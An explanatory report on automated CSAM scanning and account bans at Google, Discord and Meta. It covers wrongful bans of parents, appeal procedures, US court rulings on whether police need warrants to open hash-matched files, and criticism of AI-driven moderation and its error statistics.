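The evidence in Mark's favour was harder to find. His wife had sent the photos to the doctor from her own phone, through the health provider's system, so the messages that explained them were probably not in his Google account. But the police investigator had obtained the contents of that account and cleared Mark, apparently without managing to speak to him. The account may have contained enough to settle the question, or the investigator may have been answering a different one, whether the evidence met the legal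 definition of a crime.

Stratechery's commentary frames the problem as one of scienter, the legal term for a person's knowledge of the nature of their act. American courts require some proof of scienter before they convict anyone over CSAM, but a Google reviewer in effect decided the matter without hearing from Mark. The law professor Kate Klonick similarly told Hill, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that a photo does not show the intentions of the person who took it.

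Reviewers also can't see other innocent or half-innocent motives. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported for alleged CSAM. The researchers judged that 75% of the users had no malicious intent and had sent the images for reasons such as outrage or a bad joke. Unlike the two fathers, these users may well have been passing on real abuse images.

In a case like Mark's, strangers who search the account for the reason behind a photo learn about a child's illness and his parents' bedroom. They may also find evidence of something unrelated. EFF gives the example of police who find signs of drug use and decide to prosecute that.

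Google could instead ask the user. This would expose much less private information, but it would also alert a real abuser, who could then destroy evidence. Jasper gave a related reason for limiting what Google tells suspended users, saying that a fuller explanation might interfere with a police investigation.

That reason no longer applied once the police had closed Mark's case. By then he was offering an explanation and an official document that supported it, and Google could have considered both without intruding further on his privacy. The second refusal is much harder to excuse than the original mistake, which was hard to avoid.

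### Google's defence

Google told Gizmodo that it follows American law in defining CSAM, and that its child safety experts review flagged content for accuracy and consult paediatricians to help recognise users who may be seeking medical advice. It added that it reinstates accounts closed in error. Jasper later said the reviewers have backgrounds in fields such as law, social work and cyber investigations, and that Google updates their training with advice from medical professionals. Jasper also wrote that the software is designed not to flag harmless scenes such as a child playing in the bath.

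These precautions were meant for the kind of photo the fathers took, and they failed twice in two days. Nobody outside Google knows how many medical photos its reviewers cleared in the same period, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. But the two failures show that paediatric training cannot replace asking a doctor about a doubtful case or phoning the family's clinic.

The cases its searches find give Google a better argument. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about images of primary-school children in a classroom. Some of the images were new to Google, and the account holder seemed to have made them. The report led the police to two children, whom they protected. Another report exposed a medical professional who was abusing patients, so reviewers can't clear every picture taken in a clinical setting.

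The law also gives a reviewer who is unsure about an explicit photo of a child good reason to report it. American providers must report apparent CSAM when they find it and face heavy penalties if they don't, as Techdirt notes. But this reporting duty did not require Google to close the accounts permanently, or to keep them closed after the police had finished investigating.

The investigator wrote that there had been no crime. Google could reply that its rules may be stricter than the criminal law, and that police drop cases for many reasons, including lack of evidence, but this would be more persuasive if he had written only that he could not prove a crime.

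Techdirt suggests a less flattering explanation. If Google reinstated a user who later turned out to be an abuser, the press would harshly criticize the company, whereas wrongly banning a father does it little harm. Stratechery regards the scanning itself as a difficult trade-off, but calls Google "unquestionably wrong" not to restore the accounts. That seems right on the evidence Hill published.

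### Appeals since 2022

In October 2022, two months after Hill's article, Jasper promised to accept outside documents in appeals, including papers from law enforcement agencies. Mark had already sent Google a police report, so the promise matters for people like him only if reviewers now give such documents more weight. Google's log of changes to its policy on disabled accounts shows that the company added a "Start Appeal" step in November 2022 and limited the number of appeals for some violations in June 2023.

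Google's current rules allow two appeals in child abuse cases. A user whose first appeal fails can submit a second with more information, which a Google reviewer evaluates. Google closes any later appeals. Mark appealed twice, ten months apart, and had the police report only for the second appeal. A frightened parent might use up both appeals in the first week and have none left when the police cleared them.

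Anyone who appeals also agrees to let Google review the account's data. Google thus repeats the wider search, this time with the user's consent, but someone who has just lost their email and family photos cannot easily refuse.

Other changes are more clearly improvements. Google now lists penalties short of closing the account, including an educational warning and the loss of particular services. A father in Mark's position might keep his phone number while he argued about his photos. The company also promises to consider "context and nuance", but it does not say what a reviewer must check before deciding that a photo has no innocent explanation. Its transparency site still describes the reviewers as "highly specialized and trained", the words Jasper used in 2022.

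### How many accounts, and how many mistakes

In the first half of 2022, Google sent NCMEC more than a million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts, according to Jasper. One edition of Google's Transparency Report lists 599,046 reports and 360,375 accounts closed or restricted. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 53,000 reports in 30 days. Automated detection found 99.57% of the content that Google reported in the second half of 2025.

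Brooks also says that software tagged about 50,000 files in those 30 days as probably AI-generated, around 6% of the files it analysed, which implies a total of more than 800,000 files a month. If one in ten is new, as in 2022, specialists must be confirming nearly 3,000 new files a day, besides those they reject. At that volume, it would be expensive to investigate the background of every doubtful picture.

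The Transparency Report does not give the number of accounts Google reinstates worldwide. In the European Union, Google restored 19 accounts after 216 appeals in 2024, up from 10 after 297 appeals in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). These low numbers could mean that Google makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them. Both of Mark's appeals would have been counted as failed complaints in figures like these.

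### Later cases

Some users got their accounts back after a journalist intervened. In 2022 a mother in Colorado waited four months, and Google restored her account only after The New York Times raised her case, according to Pixel Envy. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that app developer Mark Russo uploaded a set of AI training images to Google Drive in 2025 without knowing that it contained CSAM. Researchers had used the set widely. Russo reported it to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but his accounts stayed closed for months, until 404 Media asked Google about them.

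Google's system was right about Russo's files. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the collection, called NudeNet, and found several abuse images among more than 700,000 pictures. A reviewer who looked at one of those images would have been right to confirm that it showed abuse. To learn that Russo had downloaded a research dataset, the reviewer would have had to look at the rest of the folder or ask him.

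PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints in February from Reddit users who believed that Google had mistaken family photos for CSAM. One had backed up 6,000 photos of his niece and nephews. He got his account back within a day of a second appeal, in which he asked for a human specialist and pointed to videos from the day his niece was born. Another user said that Google rejected his appeal in ten minutes, which is hardly long enough to examine a picture's context. These reports come from the users themselves, and nobody has confirmed which files led to the bans.

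Google can respond much faster. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer's post about his ban went viral in November 2026, and that within about two days Google had called the suspension "a mistake on our part". The ban came from Google's anti-hijacking systems and had nothing to do with CSAM, so the developer could complain in public without being suspected of child abuse. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, told Hill in 2022 that there could be thousands more cases like those of the two fathers, and that most people in their position would probably keep quiet.

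## When a company employee opens the file: CyberTipline reports and United States courts

A Google reviewer had looked at the two fathers' photos before the police received them, so officers could probably open the flagged photos without a warrant. The San Francisco police still needed one for the rest of Mark's account. If no employee had looked, the police might have needed a warrant even for the files Google sent them. Federal appeals courts disagree about that, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

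### From the provider to the police

U.S. federal law requires a provider that knows of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The law does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material.

Providers' lack of a duty to search helps prosecutors. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant, but it binds only the government and those who act for it. If Congress ordered providers to scan, defendants could argue that each scan was a government search. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Blocker* (2026), the defendant argued that this was already true under present law because Dropbox had promised to report CSAM and NCMEC had supplied detection software in return. The judges were doubtful, noting that courts treat FedEx's searches as private even though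 it routinely tells drug agents what it finds in parcels. Dropbox also had its own business reasons for keeping CSAM off its service.

A law that required human review could raise the same problem, because a company employee who opened a file on the government's orders might count as a government agent.

NCMEC makes each report available to the appropriate police force. The report typically includes the suspect files, and Google also states in its reports whether anyone at the company viewed them. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) concerned 156 files that Nico Lowers put on Google Drive in September 2019, all of which matched Google's list. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them, and Google identified those files in its report. An NCMEC employee then opened the same 31 but not the other 125.

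NCMEC has had reason to be careful about opening files since *United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 decision by the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court. AOL's software had flagged one attachment in an email as a match. NCMEC opened the email and viewed that attachment and three others. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion, which treated NCMEC as part of the government. He reasoned that NCMEC had gone further than AOL, because the email and the other attachments could have held private, lawful material. The Fifth Circuit disagreed about NCMEC's status in 2021, and the Seventh Circuit has assumed without deciding that *Ackerman* is right. Where *Ackerman* applies, NCMEC takes a legal risk if it opens a file that no one at the provider has opened.

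A file can therefore reach the police without anyone having opened it. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software flagged about 220 files in Stephen Johnson's Drive account in October 2020 and sent NCMEC 19 reports without human review. NCMEC's computers forwarded the reports, also without human input. Thomas Sullivan, a Washington detective, was the first person in this chain to open any of the files. He looked at three or four videos that December and confirmed that they were CSAM. A false match would have exposed Johnson's private videos to a police officer before anyone else had checked them.

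The software was the video tool CSAI Match. Outside partners who use it are supposed to confirm each match before reporting it, but Google did not always do so.

### Why companies don't look

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that companies submit many CyberTipline reports automatically, typically after a match with known imagery. She drew on two Stanford studies based on interviews: a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study of the CyberTipline and a later one of AI-generated CSAM. Both found that companies have an incentive to report freely and leave NCMEC and the police to sort out the results. One platform employee told the researchers that "all companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something".

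The volume of matches only partly explains why a company would skip review. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit, and 1.47 million in 2023. If a reviewer spent one minute on each report and worked 1,800 hours a year, Google would have needed about 14 reviewers for its 2023 reports. If each report held roughly 12 files, as Johnson's did, and each file took a minute, it would have needed about 160. A company of Google's size could afford either number. Meta, with more than 30.6 million reports that year, would have needed over 280 reviewers at one minute per report, and far more at one minute per file.

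The harm to staff is harder to solve with money, because nobody should look at such material for eight hours a day. Pfefferkorn writes that the work was psychologically damaging even before generative AI, and people at the platforms told the researchers that AI-made material tends to be more violent or extreme. Another viewing can also violate the children in known images again. Baker and Wallentine, in *CSAM and Hash-Matching*, an article for police, count fewer viewings among the main benefits of hash-matching.

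The law encourages companies to report too much, because they face penalties for failing to report, while most fields on the CyberTipline form are optional. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that Congress took up again in 2025, would add penalties of $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly leaving out certain information, including whether an image is AI-generated, if the provider can reasonably find out.

Somebody may have to study the picture to tell whether it is AI-generated. One company told the Stanford researchers that it still decides this by hand, and NCMEC staff said they receive AI-generated files that aren't labeled as such. A mistake may lead officers to search for a child who does not exist, or to set aside a picture of a real child. So even when the match is correct, a reviewer who opens the file can help the police choose which reports to investigate first. When providers skip this work,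 Pfefferkorn writes, NCMEC and the police have to sort through a large number of reports of very uneven quality.

### The private search doctrine

The reviewer matters legally because of the private search doctrine, which American courts developed for parcels. If a private person has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go further. A lower-court ruling published by FindLaw traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases.

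In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees examined a damaged package and found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder. They called in a federal drug agent, who also looked through the package without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because there was "a virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else of significance and that the agent would learn only what the employees could already tell him. Since the employees had seen the contents, the owners no longer had any privacy in them for the agent to invade.

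*Walter v. United States* (1980) limits what government agents may examine without a warrant after a private search. A carrier delivered boxes of films to the wrong business, where employees opened the boxes and read explicit descriptions on the labels but did not watch the films. Government agents later watched them without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the agents had gone beyond the private search.

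Digital files make the limit harder to apply. In *United States v. Lichtenberger*, a woman found CSAM on her boyfriend's laptop and clicked through images while an officer watched. According to Baker and Wallentine, the Sixth Circuit ruled against the police because the officer could not be virtually certain that he was seeing only what she had already seen.

If the police break these rules, a judge may suppress the evidence, so prosecutors cannot use it. But courts often admit the evidence if officers reasonably believed they were following the law, or if the link between the illegal search and the later discovery of the evidence is weak.

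The comparison with Jacobsen is fairly easy when a company reviewer has opened the file. The reviewer corresponds to the FedEx employee, and the officer looks at the same picture again. The comparison is harder when only software has checked the file. A person probably viewed an identical picture when it went on the list, but nobody has opened this user's copy.

### Does a match show what the file contains?

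The table below compares seven federal appeals rulings from 2018 to 2026. In each case, software matched a user's files with known CSAM, an officer opened files that no employee had viewed, and the defendant argued that the police needed a warrant to do so. Henry Reddick had uploaded images to Microsoft's SkyDrive, and William Miller's files were in Gmail. Luke Wilson had sent his as email attachments (*United States v. Wilson*, Ninth Circuit, 2021). Ryan Maher had uploaded a single image (Second Circuit, 2024). In *United States v. Brillhart* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026), Google employees had viewed three of the four files from Richard Brillhart's accounts, so the dispute concerned only the fourth.

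| Case | Court | Did police need a warrant to open the unviewed file? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddick, 2018 | Fifth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| Miller, 2020 | Sixth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| Wilson, 2021 | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Ruling admitting it reversed, conviction vacated |
| Maher, 2024 | Second Circuit | Yes | Admitted, because police acted in good faith |
| Lowers, March 2026 | Fourth Circuit | Yes | Admitted, because the link to the search was too weak |
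| Brillhart, July 2026 | Eleventh Circuit | No | Admitted |
| Johnson, July 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Not decided | Admitted |

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits relied on the accuracy of hash matching. They reasoned that if the user's file is the same as one that a person has already judged to be CSAM, an officer who opens it learns nothing new. The Sixth Circuit added that software compares pictures better than people do, because people don't check them pixel by pixel.

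The Ninth Circuit looked instead at what Wilson's investigator gained by opening the attachments. Google had not told him in any detail what the pictures showed. After viewing them, he described them at length in his applications for warrants to search Wilson's email and home. The government also failed to prove that Google employees had previously seen exact duplicates of Wilson's files.

The Second Circuit made a different argument, that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Maher could not have objected to a search of the file that someone at Google originally viewed, because it wasn't his. By the same logic, the judges held, Google's inspection of that file could not end Maher's privacy in his own file. The Fourth Circuit agreed in Lowers, though one of the three judges on the panel, Robert King, would have applied the private search doctrine.

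Brillhart contains the fullest reply to these arguments. All three courts that required warrants had compared a hash to the labels on the film boxes in Walter. The Eleventh Circuit thought this was technically wrong, because anyone can write a label, while software computes a hash from the file itself. The hash here seems to have been an MD5, an exact hash with about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

The judges also gave little weight to the lack of detail in a hash report. They had earlier let federal agents examine a parcel's contents more thoroughly than FedEx employees had, so they read the rule as governing which items the police look at, rather than how closely. On the objection that the right is personal, they reasoned that the match itself links the file to the suspect, because it shows that the file once judged to be CSAM is in the suspect's own account.

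A hash match is good evidence that two files are the same, but weaker evidence of what the file shows. The description in the report comes from the category that a reviewer assigned when the file went on the list, such as "B1", which providers use for a pubescent minor in a sex act. If the reviewer was mistaken, every later match with that entry repeats the mistake. If one listed file in a thousand is not CSAM, and all listed files match equally often, one match in a thousand will mislead the police even if the software never confuses two files.

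In Lowers, the prosecutors gave the Fourth Circuit no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were or how often its software matched different files. According to a Google affidavit, the method found "exact or very similar" imagery. In Brillhart, by contrast, witnesses testified without contradiction that files with the same hash are the same file. This difference in evidence helps explain why the two courts described the reliability of Google's system so differently, though the Fourth Circuit's argument about personal rights would apply even to a perfect match.

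The courts also see a biased sample of matches. A person whose holiday photo matches by mistake has no criminal trial, and so no reason to ask a court to suppress evidence. The defendants who do ask are people whose files really were CSAM, so a judge could hear dozens of these cases without seeing a false match.

### Matches that are only close

The three rulings in the table that required no warrant depend on the matches being exact, or at least on the judges' understanding that they were. The Eleventh Circuit supported its view of hashing with several error rates from other cases. One of these, "one in fifty billion", is the same unexplained number that the European Commission gave for PhotoDNA, and it doesn't apply to an exact hash such as MD5.

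Reddick's case may involve the same confusion. The D.C. and Eleventh Circuits both describe the files as identical to known CSAM, but according to Baker and Wallentine, Microsoft found them using PhotoDNA as well as hash matching. If the disputed files matched only under PhotoDNA, the Fifth Circuit allowed the police to open files that might have resembled known CSAM without being identical to it.

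In Johnson, the D.C. Circuit noted that an officer who opens a video flagged by CSAI Match may see footage that no one at Google has ever viewed. CSAI Match flags a video if any part of it matches part of a known one, even if somebody has modified the video or mixed it with lawful material. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. They instead assumed that Sullivan had needed a warrant and admitted the evidence on other grounds.

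Employee review therefore matters most for the kinds of detection that make the most mistakes. In Texas, Kentucky and Florida, which lie in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, the police can open an exact match whether or not anyone at the company has viewed the file. If the match is perceptual, their search is much more likely to hold up in court if an employee has viewed the file. The Eleventh Circuit also left open whether a private search must involve a person. The answer could decide how courts treat a file that only a classifier has flagged, since no person has ever judged any copy of it.

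### Consent in the small print

Prosecutors also argue that users consent to a search when they accept terms of service that let the provider inspect their files and disclose what it finds. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether an employee opened the file. In Blocker, the Seventh Circuit held that accepting such terms was valid consent. Dropbox's terms said only that it "may" look, but the judges thought permission was enough. A person who tells the police they may search a house has consented even if the police never search it.

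Raymond Randolph, one of the three judges in Johnson, would have decided that case on similar grounds. Google had told Johnson that it might monitor his account and would report CSAM, so Randolph thought Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files. He compared the software to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs, and thought it irrelevant that no human had looked.

The Second and Fourth Circuits reject this reasoning. According to the Fourth Circuit, Google's warning reduces a user's privacy but doesn't eliminate it, and people can expect the police to respect files in online storage as they would files in a filing cabinet. Law professor Orin Kerr argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that a private contract governs the relationship between a user and a company and cannot define the user's rights against the government.

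Kerr's argument is stronger, at least for anyone worried about innocent users. Everyone on Dropbox accepts the same terms, including people whose files match by mistake. The sniffer dog is also a poor comparison for a perceptual hash, which can match a lawful picture because of how it looks.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided a related case, *Chatrie v. United States*, about demands for the location data of phones near a crime. *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority against the practice. She wrote that people do not share private information in a way that lets it pass freely to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", a point that may matter for stored photos.

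Adam Blocker's lawyers rely on that sentence. In October, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether terms of service can still authorise a search without a warrant. A victory for Blocker would weaken the argument that users consent to such searches, but would not necessarily decide what a hash match reveals.

A Wisconsin case raises that issue more directly. Snapchat's software matched a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, and a detective watched it without a warrant. Courthouse News reported that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for the police in January 2026, reasoning that the government had "merely reviewed the full CyberTip". Gasper appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. The docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the state first chose not to respond, but the justices asked it to and scheduled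 the case for their 28 September conference.

Wisconsin opposes U.S. Supreme Court review of the Snapchat CyberTip search dispute. According to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026), the state argued that the ruling was not final, that the case was a "poor vehicle" for resolving the disagreement, and that the prosecution could continue without the disputed evidence.

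### What a warrant would add

Even where courts require a warrant to open a matched file, the police can usually get one. A judge must find probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Second Circuit thought Google's match might well have been enough for probable cause in Maher's case. Baker and Wallentine advise officers to get a warrant when in doubt.

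Detective Sullivan had opened the first few of Johnson's videos when a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant to view the files. His application left out what he had already seen. The magistrate judge agreed that it established probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he believed Sullivan didn't need one. Sullivan then opened all the files. The D.C. Circuit held that he was entitled to rely on the judge's advice.

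The Seventh Circuit's August 2026 decision, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), concerned four reports that nobody at Microsoft, Google or NCMEC had viewed. An agent opened the images without a warrant, then described them in a successful application to search Braun's home. On appeal, the government did not defend opening the images, and it conceded that a CyberTipline report alone doesn't justify searching the address linked to it.

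The judges upheld the warrant anyway. Besides the companies' record of reliable reports, one file had a name that pointed to abuse, and Braun's son had told a teacher in 2015 that his father talked online with very young girls. Without such extra facts, an officer would want to describe the pictures to the judge, which is easier to do lawfully if a company reviewer has already opened them.

Lowers shows that the legality of a police search can depend on which files the reviewers opened. The detective could have started with the 31 files that Google and NCMEC had viewed, but she opened at least three of the 125 they had not viewed and used her descriptions of them to get two warrants. The Fourth Circuit found a violation but admitted the evidence because the police found it months later, after several further steps, including Lowers's consent to a search of his phone.

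A warrant protects an innocent user less than it seems to. The judge sees only the application, not the picture, and usually cannot tell when a reported match to known CSAM is false. The judge will probably issue the warrant, and the officer will open the photo. The procedure makes officers explain their reasons and leaves a record that a defendant can challenge later, but it does little to find the mistake, which someone can discover only by looking at the photo.

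### Screening and access

A company reviewer can make that check before the police are involved. In the invented example of a billion uploads, reviewing files before acting on them cut the number of innocent files reported from 1,000 to 50. Without company review, police in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits would need warrants to open the files, but if judges granted almost every request, police could still see far more innocent pictures than they would after a company review.

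The 50 people whose files the reviewer wrongly confirmed would be worse off in one respect, because the police could open those files without a judge's approval. The two fathers were in this position. A judge probably would not have protected them, since a trained reviewer's report that a new photo showed abuse would have strongly supported a warrant.

On these numbers, review does innocent users more good than harm with respect to the police. Employees still see all 1,000 innocent files, and the Fourth Amendment does not prevent this loss of privacy because the company is a private party.

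The balance between catching errors and protecting privacy depends on whether reviewers really judge the pictures. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reading of the private search doctrine, a private search doesn't have to be especially thorough, so a reviewer who confirms every match after a glance may give the police the same access as one who examines each file. If a company's reviewers only glanced, officers could open more files without a warrant than if there were no review, but almost as many innocent people would be reported.

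## Discord and Meta in 2026: bans without working human review

Between May and early July 2026, the chat service Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts for posting harmless pictures. According to Discord, its reviewers cleared the pictures, but the bans stayed in place. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, people who lost their accounts that year complained that they could not get a person to review their cases.

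### Cleared but still banned

Discord explained the failure in a thread on X, which donn copied to the forum Tildes in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. The service compares uploads with known harmful material and gets some false matches. After a match, the system was supposed to pause the user's uploads until a member of Discord's Trust and Safety team had checked the file. A bug made it ban the account instead and stopped it from lifting the ban when the reviewer cleared the file.

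| Stage | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds a match | It pauses the user's uploads | It banned the account |
| A reviewer opens the file | The user keeps the account in the meantime | The user had already lost the account |
| The reviewer clears the file | Uploads resume | The ban stayed |

Press accounts differ on whether anyone looked at the pictures. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-written summary, says the false flags bypassed human review. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* likewise blames a failed review safeguard. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* says it is hard to imagine a person deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban.

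According to Discord, nobody decided that. The company says staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the review came after the ban and had no effect on it. Discord's explanation leaves out how quickly staff got to each account, and no outsider has published a check of it.

Grids explain only a small part of the mistaken bans, although most of the coverage was about them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists spreadsheets, chessboards and game images among the harmless uploads. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, who attributed about 200 bans to "grid-like images" and about 8,000 to "other benign images". Neither he nor the thread explained what the other images showed or which entries they had matched. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for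 Benign Images* (2026) reports one user's claim that Discord permanently banned him for CSAM over a Minecraft screenshot.

Human review reduced these users' privacy and gave them little protection in return. Discord's staff opened harmless files that people had posted in their chats and cleared thousands of users, but all of them still lost their accounts. The review may have kept some of them from being reported to the police, if Discord files reports only after a reviewer confirms a match, but the thread does not mention reports to NCMEC.

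### Why nobody noticed for two months

Discord admitted that it "should have caught this sooner" but did not explain why it had not. A rise in bans probably isn't what exposed the bug. If the bug began on 1 May, the 8,200 bans up to the first days of July average about 130 a day, and a later start would make that average higher. The weekend when the problem came to light added about 200 bans, or 100 a day, which is below the average.

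The pictures that got users banned that weekend had something obvious in common. A user posted on X that any image of a square grid would get an account banned, and other people could recognise their own case. Before that, each user had lost an account over a different harmless picture and had no way to find the others. Some had probably received notices that mentioned child abuse, which few people would want to discuss in public.

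The reviewers could not easily have noticed the bug because, as far as they could tell, a case ended when they cleared the file. To find it, someone at Discord had to compare the reviewers' decisions with the accounts' status. A daily list of accounts still banned after a reviewer had cleared them should have been empty, but by July it would have held about 8,000. Discord published its total within days of the weekend, so it evidently had the records to make such a list.

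Overall figures would not have helped much either, because the bug hit only about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. Appeals could have been a better warning, since thousands of people had the same unusual complaint, but Discord has not disclosed how many appealed or what answers they got. One Tildes user recalled that Discord had automatically denied an appeal over an earlier spam restriction. If Discord also denied appeals automatically in May and June, it discarded its best evidence of the bug.

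Discord announced that it had unbanned everyone affected. According to Windows Central, X users attached a note to the announcement disputing this. After an earlier wave of bans linked to the game Marvel Rivals, Discord had sent affected users three months of its paid Nitro service, as Keverenge reported on TechIssuesToday. In the July thread, Discord offered an apology of sorts and invited anyone who still had a problem to reply.

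### Meta's move to software

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods (Meta, 2026). It would also rely less on outside companies for reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of these companies. Meta also introduced an AI support assistant that typically answers users in under five seconds.

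Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New York Times, describes the March plan as also giving AI power over appeals. Meta's wording allows for both, because people could have a key role in how the company handles appeals, for example by setting the rules, without reading individual appeals.

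Some months later Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees had told the Guardian some remaining teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

### Appeals that nobody seems to read

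Some of the people Meta banned by mistake were accused of child exploitation. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted something illegal, Meta's system may have identified the file correctly but punished the wrong person. A reviewer could have found that mistake only by checking the login history or asking Rodney. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

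Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs a children's gym in Santa Barbara, lost his business accounts, a personal account and an account for his dog. According to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, Meta cited child sexual exploitation, the same reason it gave another user, Diego Urbina. Both men appealed without success and got their accounts back with the station's help.

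Other users lost accounts for reasons that had nothing to do with children. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception, but never told them which post was at fault, according to Notebookcheck. Hanson appealed. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review.

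Jasmine Ault of Toronto had an even shorter wait in September, learning within minutes of her appeal that Meta had closed her case. Afterwards she could reach only chatbots. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, adds that Meta's only explanation for closing her 20-year-old Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules". A user who doesn't know which rule or post was at issue can hardly supply the missing context that is supposed to be the main advantage of review on appeal.

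Human review does not guarantee a correct decision. In a 2025 case reported by the BBC and relayed by Slashdot, a human moderator apparently double-checked a man's Instagram ban and upheld it. The next month, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to have humans review appeals. The group behind it, People Over Platforms, also offers to recover accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation. The group therefore has an interest in the matter. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funded to judge its moderation decisions, has made the same complaint. Board member Michael McConnell wrote in July that users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque,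 impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

Journalists hear mostly from people whose appeals failed, so these stories cannot show how often appeals succeed. Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions directly with the platforms over two years, and about 30% of those complaints succeeded, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of reversals at almost 50 million.

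Those reversals come from many platforms and include decisions about single posts and reduced visibility as well as bans. The totals do not separate decisions made by people from those made by software. The low success rate of CSAM appeals to Google in the EU suggests that appeals succeed far less often when the accusation is this serious, though some of that difference must come from accusations that were correct.

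### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools, but the users' failed appeals are still evidence about how Meta handles complaints.

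Meta later told the Guardian that the two figures were averages from its "latest tests". It gave no details of the tests, so the figures are hard to interpret.

First, the error rate can fall without reducing the number of errors. If software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. This could realistically happen with Meta's system, which the company advertises as finding more violations in more languages. To judge whether errors had fallen, outsiders would need the number of decisions as well as the error rate, with wrongful removals and missed violations counted separately.

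Meta's existing data give very different error rates depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the company's finding that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. For that quarter, the third of 2025, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with at least 36.5 million and 16.2 million false positives respectively. The 0.1% figure is so low because its denominator includes all the posts that nobody ever questioned. For someone whose post was removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that were mistakes, which was up to about one in ten.

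If the 13% reduction applied directly to Facebook's 36.5 million false positives, nearly 32 million would remain. Meta also reported that its false positives more than doubled during part of the following quarter, a much larger change than a 13% reduction. A test run while the system is working normally may be a poor guide to how many people lose their accounts when it malfunctions.

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. In March Meta reported that the rate of mistakes had fallen by more than 60% in early tests on adult sexual solicitation. If that figure and the 13% measure the same thing, other subjects must have improved by much less than 13%, or got worse. Employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. A result that combines scams, spam and nudity does not show whether the software accurately identifies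 who has posted child abuse material, where a mistake does the most damage.

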